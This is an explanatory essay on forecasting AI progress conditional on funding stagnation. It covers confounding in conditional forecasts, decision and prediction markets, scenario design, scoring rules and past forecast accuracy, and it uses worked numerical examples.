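Funding stagnates with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Disappointing technology accounts for 0.24 of that, so a forecaster who sees funding stagnate should raise the chance of disappointment from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The chance of the milestone is then

0.63 × 0.10 + 0.37 × 0.45 ≈ 0.23.

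If funding does not stagnate, the chance of disappointment falls to about 0.10, and the chance of the milestone is

0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 0.56.

Now suppose that something unconnected with AI's prospects determines funding, such as a law that takes effect however well the technology is doing. The law is no evidence about the technology, so the chance of disappointment stays at 0.3. The milestone's chance is

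0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.345

if the law makes funding stagnate, and

0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.465

if it keeps funding growing. The apparent gap of 0.33 shrinks to an effect of 0.12. The other 0.21 arises because funding stagnates more often when the technology is disappointing.

Statisticians write P(M | S) for the chance of the milestone M when they observe stagnation S, and P(M | do(S)) for its chance when someone imposes stagnation from outside. If T is the state of the technology, then

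P(M | S) = Σ P(M | S, T) × P(T | S)

P(M | do(S)) = Σ P(M | S, T) × P(T),

where each sum runs over the two states. The formulas differ only in how they weight those states. The second one is correct only if T is the sole common cause of funding and progress. With several common causes, the forecaster would have to include them all.

Knowing why funding stagnated changes the forecast. The chance of the milestone is 0.10 if the forecaster learns that the technology disappointed, and 0.345 if they learn that interest rates rose enough to stop investment however well AI was doing. The figure of 0.23 is right only for someone who knows that funding stagnated and nothing else.

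A common cause can also hide part of the harm from low funding. Developers might spend less because better methods let them do the same research with fewer chips. Flat funding would then be a good sign for the technology, and progress while funding was flat could look healthy even if more money would have made it faster.

### What an investor, a planner and a lawmaker need to know

An investor with a small stake can't change total funding. To estimate what shares would be worth in a slump, the investor needs the chance of reaching the milestone given stagnation, which is 0.23. An owner that provides most of a company's money, as Alphabet does for Waymo, also needs to know what effect withdrawing its own funding would have.

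A planner, such as an official preparing job training for workers whom AI might replace, usually takes funding as given too. The planner needs the forecasts of 0.23 and 0.56 to prepare for the two cases, and should revise them once the reason for a funding slump becomes clear.

A lawmaker considering a limit on AI investment needs the effect of low funding, which is 0.12 (0.465 minus 0.345). Using the observed gap of 0.33 would overstate the limit's effect almost threefold. The lawmaker also has to specify the policy, because a tax on data centers and a cap on research compute could reduce spending equally but slow research by different amounts.

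A rescue after funding has already stagnated raises yet another question. By then the chance that the technology has disappointed is 0.63, and restoring the money would not change that. If the rescue fully made up for the lost funding, the chance of the milestone would rise from 0.23 to

0.63 × 0.15 + 0.37 × 0.60 ≈ 0.32.

A government that expected it to return to 0.56 would greatly overestimate what its money could buy.

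### Metaculus's forecasts of US employment

For the Metaculus question *US employment change vs 2025 given stagnant AI funding?*, 28 people have forecast the percentage change in US employment "conditional on AI funding stagnation". Metaculus users compete to make accurate forecasts without betting money. How a forecaster should interpret the condition depends on which funding stagnates. Data center spending could level off because of a power shortage, while a halt in venture funding would more likely reflect investors' doubts.

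The forecasters' main reasons mix the effects of low funding with what low funding would indicate about the economy. Two of the reasons treat funding as a cause. Slower funding would lead AI to replace fewer workers, which the forecasters expect to raise employment, and it would make productivity gains smaller. A third reason is that stagnation "mirrors dot com bubble", which they expect to lower employment in 2030. This treats stagnation mainly as a sign of a wider bust, although a collapse in AI spending could also destroy jobs directly.

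Other reasons are harder to classify. Metaculus labels "job displacement limited" and "AI adoption will slow down" as reasons for lower employment, though both would normally save jobs. The answers therefore can't be used to estimate what a funding cut would do to employment, even if they turn out to be accurate forecasts.

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* explains why the platform asks conditional questions about employment. It wants to know how much of its main forecast is due to AI, so it compares that forecast with others that assume positive economic growth or "AI benchmark stagnation", in which AI stays at roughly its 2026 abilities. Metaculus gave these figures on December 5, 2026:

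| Condition | Median change in employment, 2025–2030 | Median change, 2025–2035 | Middle half of the forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to 4.5% |
| Positive real GDP growth | −0.4% | −1.2% | −10.0% to 5.2% |
| AI benchmark stagnation | +0.9% | +0.7% | −5.2% to 6.0% |

The median forecast for 2035 is 2.9 percentage points higher with benchmark stagnation than with no condition. This difference is a poor measure of the effect of further AI progress, partly because the unconditional forecast already includes some chance of stagnation. If that chance were 30%, and medians could be averaged like means, the forecast without stagnation would be about −3.5%, and the gap between the forecasts with and without stagnation would be 4.2 points.

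Stagnation could also have causes that affect employment in other ways. Forecasters on the benchmark question, Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, mention possible economic crashes and a fall in the value of technology companies. If these concerns lowered their estimates, the comparison understates how many jobs AI progress itself would remove. But forecasters also expect today's models to become cheaper and spread further, and this effect of AI would continue during stagnation.

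One professional forecaster explicitly considered an intervention in which AI stops getting much better, "all else somehow being equal (never mind how)". On the question about economic growth, by contrast, Metaculus lists "Positive GDP excludes recessions" among the main reasons for the forecast. A forecaster who gives that reason is using the condition as information, which is sensible because nobody can impose economic growth directly.

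The groups of forecasters also differ. 61 people forecast employment in 2035 without a condition, and 48 forecast it given benchmark stagnation. Metaculus says it will probably publish a comparison using the same professional forecasters throughout. This would remove differences between the groups, but the professionals could still disagree about what caused the stagnation.

### Conditional prediction markets

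In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.30 suggests a probability of about 30%. In a conditional market, traders get their money back if a specified condition isn't met. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1999 that organizations should use such markets to make decisions. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, include an example that compares the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it doesn't.

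Hanson also proposed markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. He guessed that setting them up would cost about $1 million (Open Philanthropy, 2014). A chief executive's departure is easy to verify, and the share price responds fairly soon. The markets could also draw on information from many people who would never attend a board meeting.

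A similar pair of markets could cover an AI milestone with and without stagnant funding. In the worked example, well-informed traders would set the prices at $0.23 with stagnant funding and $0.56 without it. Both prices would be good forecasts, but the difference between them would not be the effect of funding.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight raised this objection in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. The essay's example is a market, played for points, on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon that year. The implied chance was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. A no-fly zone might have led to fighting that escalated, but declaring one might also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other risks. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same general point in 2015.

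Prices can mislead even when the organizers promise to follow them. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives an example with two coins. (Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision markets.) Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. The organizers will flip whichever coin's contract has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders will learn the truth about B before the market closes, B's contract is worth buying at any price below $1. It pays $1 if B always lands heads, and if B always lands tails, its price collapses and buyers get their money back.

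Bolton Bailey ran this coin example as a real market and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before closing. Until then, traders had bid B far above A, as Dynomight predicted, but the prices were correct by the close. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the early prices were biased, but he attributes the bias to traders setting prices before the information that affected the decision appeared. He would avoid this by measuring prices just before a clearly announced decision. If the right moment is uncertain, the organizers could hold a new market at each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options.

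Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* adds that observing a decision and intervening to set it lead to different estimates only if the decision-maker uses information that the prices don't contain. Hanson therefore wants insiders to trade, or market prices to determine the decision, and thinks serious errors would be rare.

AI funding does not fit these conditions. Thousands of investors decide at different times, and a developer's managers see the results of a training run long before most traders do, so they could cut spending because of a failed run months before anyone else learned the reason. Even by Hanson's account, a market conditional on stagnant AI funding would be a poor guide to the effects of stagnation.

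*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would remain even if the market made the decision. Suppose traders' bets decide whether to approve a bailout before a possible economic crisis. If traders believe the market would approve a bailout only when a crisis was coming, they will expect bad times whenever it is approved, and the bailout will look harmful even if it would help. The same could happen in a market that decides whether to rescue AI developers. Such a belief could sustain itself, but the essay does not establish how often traders would settle on one.

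The essay's real-world evidence comes from Ford, which ran internal markets on whether customers would like new car features, conditional on Ford testing those features in market research. Features with low and intermediate market prices did worse than those prices implied. Employees may have reasoned that any feature Ford chose to test was probably better than it looked. But Ford also changed the markets partway through and may have refunded bets on features it never tested, so the explanation is uncertain.

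### Random assignment and its limits

A decision made by a coin flip has no common cause with the outcome. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the organizers refund every bet and use the prices to help them decide however they like. On a 20, they choose at random and the bets count. Traders can win or lose only when the choice is random, so they have to estimate the decision's effect.

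The market must refund bets whenever a coin flip did not determine funding. In the worked example, suppose a coin flip determined funding 5% of the time and traders' bets always counted. The gap between the two prices would shrink only from 0.33 to 0.32, because the prices would still mostly reflect the other 95% of cases. If bets counted only after a coin flip, the gap would be exactly 0.12. Hanson has suggested randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept. One reader asked whether bets would then have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the example suggests that they would.

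*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes refunding bets 99.9% of the time, so that the organizers almost never have to make a random choice. But traders would not spend an hour on research for a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing a $10,000 subsidy. The organizers would have to offer $10 million, which they would get back 99.9% of the time. By the essay's estimate, an insurer could take on this risk for about $10,010. Several readers replied that someone would still have to tie up a lot of money that could earn interest elsewhere. Using the same money to run 1,000 markets, only one of which would count, would reduce this problem.

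Rare settlement also makes it cheaper to manipulate prices. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, two firms compete for a government contract, and bets count 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. By inflating its own price, the worse firm could win the contract 79% of the time while risking its money only 0.5% of the time. It could put up almost 160 times the contract's value and still break even. Defenders correctly answer that larger subsidies would, on average, attract traders to correct the price, but those traders would also need a lot of money and would almost never be paid.

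*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a more general method. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and a contract's payout is divided by that chance. If an option has a 5% chance, its winning contracts pay $20 instead of $1 if that option is chosen. Their average payout is still 0.05 × $20 = $1, so traders who care only about average profit have the same reason to be honest about unlikely options as about likely ones.

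If the organizers always choose the option with the best forecast, instead of choosing partly at random, traders may gain by misleading them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by causing a worse option to win. But random choice means sometimes taking an option that everyone expects to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking instead for forecasts of proxies, which the organizers can observe and score separately from their decision. The organizers can then always choose the best-looking option, though forecasts of a weak proxy would be a poor guide.

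The main obstacle to measuring the effect of AI funding is that nobody can randomly assign whether the world's investors keep spending. A government could give grants or computing time by lottery to qualified research groups. This would measure how much the support helped one group while the rest of the industry carried on. It would miss much of the effect of a worldwide slump, in which groups would also have fewer new methods to copy from one another.

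### Repairs without random choice

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* proposes asking traders to predict what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In its example, an oil discovery would help both the economy and one party's election chances. Ordinary conditional prices imply that the parties' effects on GDP differ by 1.4 percentage points, when the true difference is 3. Bets on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election recover the full 3 points, because by then everyone will know whether there is oil.

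The method would also work in the AI funding example if everyone knew the state of the technology before investors decided. The later prices would be 0.10 and 0.15 if the technology had disappointed, and 0.45 and 0.60 if not. Averaging them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.345 and 0.465, the same values as if each funding path were imposed from outside. In practice, funding is not decided on a single known date, as an election is, and some of what investors know would still be private.

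Forecasters can also add the suspected cause to the condition by asking separate questions for cases where the technology disappoints and cases where it succeeds. The effect of stagnation in the example is 0.05 if the technology disappoints and 0.15 if it doesn't, which again averages 0.12. Dynomight warns that the conditions must include every common cause and leave out anything the decision itself affects. This is hard with AI revenue, because weak sales can drive investors away, but a lack of investment can also cause weak sales by leaving developers with too few chips to serve customers.

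Another option is to use a natural experiment. Hanson has suggested markets that count only if an election is very close, so the winner is almost random. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a rise in interest rates for reasons unrelated to AI. This would not isolate the effect of AI funding, because higher rates would also leave developers' customers with less to spend.

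## How to state and check forecasts that depend on funding

The same fall in funding can support different forecasts depending on its cause, so a forecast should specify both the fall and its cause. Many claims specify neither. In "AI progress will stall if the money dries up", the money could be venture capital or data center budgets, "dries up" could mean a fall of 10% or 90%, and "stall" has no measure or deadline. Its author could defend the claim almost whatever happened. The same is true of "Household robots will arrive soon if investment continues".

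This table fills in the missing parts. The thresholds and probabilities are only examples.

| Part of the forecast | AI claim | Robot claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whose spending | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Venture investors in the US, Europe and Israel |
| On what | Capital expenditure plus new data center leases | Humanoid and robot foundation model companies |
| How much, and for how long | Within 10% of the 2026 total in both 2027 and 2028 | At least $6 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, about the 2025 level |
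| Cause | Ten-year US government bonds yield at least 1.5 points more than in 2026 | Any |
| Held fixed | No new legal limits on AI research or chip sales | Spending on general AI grows at least 20% a year |
| Outcome | METR estimates a 50% time horizon of at least 2,000 hours for a released model | A robot on general sale unloads the dishwasher in 95 of 100 unfamiliar homes, with no remote operator |
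| Deadline | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
| Probability | 50% (range 35–65%) | 20% (range 10–35%) |

The range covers the probabilities the forecaster gets from different reasonable models. The AI condition includes leases because a company could expand by renting while keeping its capital expenditure flat. The robot condition excludes self-driving cars because Waymo's $16 billion round does little to advance robots that load dishwashers. "Any" is an acceptable cause for someone who only needs to plan for low funding, but not for someone who wants to know what a funding cut would do.

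The AI forecast also needs a fallback, such as a named panel of judges, because METR's measure is unreliable for tasks this long and METR might drop it.

Each added condition makes the forecast clearer but less likely to apply. Suppose flat spending has a 20% chance, higher interest rates would be the cause in 30% of those cases, and lawmakers would not intervene in 80% of the cases caused by higher rates. All three conditions then have about a 5% chance of being met, and nobody can check the forecast in the other 95% of cases.

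### Dates, tables, curves and stories

A single forecast date is easy to quote and compare, but readers can't adjust it when the funding outlook changes. A table with one date per funding scenario lets them do so, if the scenarios have clear boundaries. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, forecasters estimated many of the risks under specified scenarios for AI progress. The institute says these estimates only partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress. A funding table likewise only partially identifies the effect of funding, because funding and progress share causes.

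A forecast stated as a curve gives the outcome for every level of spending. For example, under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, with c = 1, the time horizon takes ln(50)/ln(g) years to grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours if R&D compute grows g-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in R&D compute | Years to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 3.6 |
| 2-fold | 5.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 9.7 |
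| 1.3-fold | 14.9 |

Progress in 2026 was faster than this rule implies, so the shape of the curve is more useful than the dates. Slowing from fourfold to threefold growth adds about nine months, while slowing from twofold to 1.5-fold adds four years. At 2.75-fold growth, halfway between the fourfold and 1.5-fold rows, the formula gives 3.9 years, whereas averaging those two rows would give 6.2. The curve assumes steady growth, so it doesn't show the difference between an early cut and a late one, and it leaves out the cause of the slowdown.

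Stories can describe how investors, voters and rivals react to one another. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios, each with two endings. In one, "Plateau", funding dries up. A trade war makes US data centers more expensive, a recession looks likely, and AI products don't transform the economy as fast as investors had hoped.

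Companies finish the data centers already under construction, so the largest models of mid-2026 use well over 10^27 FLOP. By late 2026, companies can't pay for bigger ones. The leading developer then gambles on one last training run, with five times as much compute as any public model used. In one ending, the gains are modest, AI shares collapse and startups fail, though investors cautiously return during 2028. In the other, the run succeeds and revives investors' enthusiasm.

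The lag between the downturn and the last big training runs is realistic, since developers commit money years ahead. But readers can't use "Plateau" to estimate the effect of funding, because CFG also assumes that developers run out of good data and struggle to train reliable agents, and either problem could have stopped progress without a funding cut. CFG finished the scenarios in April 2025, and 2026 went very differently, with both spending and capabilities rising fast.

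CFG's method of choosing scenarios also limits what readers can learn from them about funding. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. It then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest. Funding is not one of the nine factors. CFG expected a global economic crisis to make AI funding scarcer, but set it aside because it treats such a crisis as a cause of changes in the other factors. It also left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, though it said these were not unlikely. The share of scenarios that contain an event therefore does not indicate how probable the event is.

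### The dispute over a three-scenario survey question

Shorter scenarios can be hard to interpret too. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle roughly half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes.

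Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the "slow" scenario described far too much progress for the lowest option. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and calling this one "slow" could have raised everyone's expectations. Metaculus forecasters at the time did not expect household robots that could do various chores until mid-2032.

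Connacher Murphy, an author of the survey report, replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" included anything slower. Murphy added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Even if every panelist read "slow" that way, the question would not help with a forecast about funding, because a collapse in investment and ordinary slow progress would fall into the same category.

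Bouchard also found that the institute presented the survey's average answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, as the chances of those scenarios. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030.

An invented example shows the difference. An expert thinks there is a 60% chance that progress will look rapid, in which case 90% of panelists will say so, and a 40% chance that it won't, in which case 10% will. The most likely share of votes is 90%, and the average share is

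0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%.

The expert could reasonably give either answer, and neither is the 60% probability. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

Wording can change answers by far more than this. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Murphy attributes this mainly to the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, so the effect on questions about funding is probably much smaller. Forecasters can check whether it is by asking two groups the same question in different words.

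### Whether scenarios need probabilities

CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive" and gives them no probabilities. Climate researchers have long disagreed about whether scenarios should have probabilities. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) argues that without them, people who assess risks have to guess how likely each path is. Some may take the highest emissions path as the most likely future, and others as an extreme case.

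*The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives the case against attaching probabilities to scenarios. The parts of a scenario depend on one another in ways that are hard to calculate, and the probabilities change with what the decision-maker does. The UK electricity company National Grid refuses to attach probabilities to its scenarios. The paper suggests ranking scenarios by plausibility as a compromise.

People can still judge how likely a scenario is without giving it a probability. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave no probabilities for the emissions scenarios in its sixth assessment. But the same assessment described the likelihood of the highest-emissions scenarios as "considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector". Anyone who used the scenarios without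 finding that passage would have missed the judgment.

Assigning probabilities also forces forecasters to notice what they have left out. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) points out that none of the IPCC's scenarios include wars. If the scenarios' probabilities had to add up to 100%, the IPCC would have needed another category for futures with wars. AI funding scenarios need an "other" category for the same reason.

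Central banks have combined probabilities with conditions in their forecasts. From 1996 the Bank of England published fan charts, which gave a range of probabilities for future inflation. The main charts assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, so the Bank was treating its own future decisions about the main rate as a condition. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended replacing the charts with alternative scenarios, partly because the public paid the charts little attention.

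In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues favor preparing for serious scenarios without first settling how likely they are. They also recommend making forecasts conditional on investment and holding tournaments that score predictions about AI over the next six to 24 months. They doubt that agencies will combine forecasting with planning unless senior officials direct them to.

Whether a conditional forecast should include the probability of its condition depends largely on who controls that condition. A lawmaker deciding whether to limit AI investment needs a forecast for each choice, but not the probability of making either one. The lawmaker also needs the probability that interest rates will rise, because that could reduce investment with or without a limit. An investor, who controls neither the law nor interest rates, needs probabilities for both.

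### Scoring the branch that occurs

Once the deadline passes, anyone can score a forecast. The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, is

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster gets the best average score by setting p equal to q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews the family of rules with this property.

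Only one of the scenarios in a conditional forecast can occur, so only the probability given for that scenario can be scored. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 0.56 chance if funding grows and a 0.23 chance if it stagnates. If funding grows and the milestone happens, the score is (0.56 − 1)², or about 0.19. A second forecaster who said 0.56 and 0.02 would get the same score, despite giving the milestone a much lower chance under stagnation.

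*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes a forecast's correctness for conditions that could occur from its correctness for conditions that had no chance of occurring. Observations can test only the first kind, and only over many repeated cases.

Even when forecasts can be scored, it takes many of them to show which forecaster is better. If events have a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will beat one who says 60% on any single question only 70% of the time. It takes about 230 independent questions before the better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead. If each question's condition is met only half the time, the forecasters must answer about 460. Questions about AI funding are rarely independent, since one crash would settle many of them at once.

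Forecasters could get more data by asking about individual companies, some of which lose funding every year. This would test beliefs about cuts at one company but not about a worldwide slump. People could also be scored on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says that this works almost as well as scoring them against real results, and it doesn't require waiting for those results. This scoring could reveal who is careless about the low-funding branch, but a whole group can be wrong about a situation none of them has seen.

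### Separating a wrong spending assumption from a wrong model

When a forecast fails, the forecaster can rerun the original model with actual spending. Suppose a model starts from a 40-hour time horizon and assumes that the horizon grows as fast as R&D compute. The forecaster expects compute to grow fourfold a year for two years, so the forecast is 40 × 4² = 640 hours, but the actual result is 240 hours.

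Developers spent less than the forecaster expected, and chips cost more. Their spending would have increased compute 2.5-fold a year at the prices the forecaster assumed, but at actual prices it increased compute twofold a year.

| Calculation | Yearly growth in compute | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 4-fold | 640 hours |
| Model rerun with actual spending | 2.5-fold | 250 hours |
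| Model rerun with actual compute | 2-fold | 160 hours |
| Actual result | 2-fold | 240 hours |

The forecast of 640 hours was 2.7 times too high because it assumed too much compute. The spending assumption inflated the forecast by a factor of 2.6, and the price assumption inflated it by a further factor of 1.6. With the correct amount of compute, the model's forecast would have been a third too low. If the result had been 640 hours, the forecast would have looked perfect even though the model underestimated progress by a factor of four.

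Climate scientists have done this with real projections, which combine a climate model with an assumption about future emissions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 old projections with what happened. Ten matched the observed rise in temperature. Fourteen matched when the researchers compared the warming for a given change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap.

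Five projections failed the first test and passed the second, so their main fault was the assumed forcing. A projection from 1970 failed the second test because its model warmed too much for a given amount of forcing, but it passed the first because it also assumed too little forcing, and the two errors canceled out. The figure *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* in the IPCC's sixth assessment uses both comparisons.

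The correction has limits. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2019) caution that different influences on the climate have different effects and that the actual forcing is uncertain. AI forecasters have a similar problem, because money spent on experiments affects progress differently from money spent on serving customers, and outsiders rarely know how much goes to each.

Comparing simple ratios also fails after an abrupt change. One of the climate scenarios held forcing roughly constant after 2000, and it failed Hausfather and colleagues' second test, although a related scenario from the same model passed. Similarly, an AI developer whose compute suddenly stopped growing would keep progressing for a while, so dividing progress by compute growth would be meaningless. Rerunning a model that includes this lag would work better.

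Forecasters have to save the forecasting model and its settings in advance, or they may adjust them to fit the result. They should also ask why spending differed from the assumption. If investors left because new AI models disappointed them, forecasters who rerun the forecast with actual spending would blame the error on funding when it began as an error about the technology.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

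In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI reports that most worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value around the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
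| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth. Cybench is the clearest exception on benchmarks. Cotra, who came third, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

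Part of the revenue error came from the starting figure. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have raised $6.4 billion to about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, because many forecasters who explained their answers expected revenue only to double or triple.

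The survey did not ask how much developers would spend, so the accurate benchmark forecasts could have come from a correct view of both spending and technology, or from two errors that canceled out. People who underestimated revenue may also have underestimated investment, in which case they overestimated what each dollar would achieve. A question about R&D compute would have made it possible to check for such errors.

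The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three levels rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, though three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and the question didn't specify how to resolve it in that case.

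Other groups were less accurate on benchmarks. In late 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that results had outpaced most of its panelists' near-term expectations. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress. The 2025 participants may have done better partly because they already expected unusually fast progress.

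### Forecasts that change the investment they assume

A published forecast can attract or discourage the money it depends on. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady pace. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The US semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its shared plans, and companies invested to avoid falling behind.

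A self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one correct value. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of success with investors' money and a 20% chance without it, and investors fund it only if forecasters give it more than a 50% chance. A forecast of 70% is correct because investors then fund the project, and a forecast of 20% is also correct because they then don't. Both forecasters could be perfectly calibrated over many such projects, even though the one who forecasts 20% deters funding that would probably have led to success.

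In other cases no single forecast is correct. Suppose a government cuts off funding whenever forecasters give a dangerous capability more than a 50% chance, and the cut lowers the chance from 70% to 20%. A forecast of 70% is then too high because it triggers the cut, while a forecast of 20% is too low because it leaves the funding in place.

A conditional forecast solves both problems. "70% with funding and 20% without" stays correct whatever investors or governments do after reading it. Boeken and colleagues show that this holds when the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated condition. AI forecasts can also affect outcomes by attracting researchers or prompting new regulation, so a condition about funding alone may not be enough.

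Scoring can reward forecasters for influencing funding. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success with funding and a 5% chance without it. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 if the project is funded and about 0.05 if it isn't. By falsely forecasting 10% for the funded case, the forecaster could scare investors away and get the better expected score. The false forecast would then never be scored, because it applies only if the project is funded.

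Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. One of their solutions bases part of the forecaster's reward on how well the decision turns out for the person who made it. In the example, a forecaster who shared in the investors' returns would lose money by scaring them away from a good project.

This solution works best when the forecaster shares the interests of whoever uses the forecast, such as a pension fund deciding whether to buy an AI developer's debt. Forecasters employed by the developer benefit when it gets the money, even if it spends the money badly. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations they make forecasts about.
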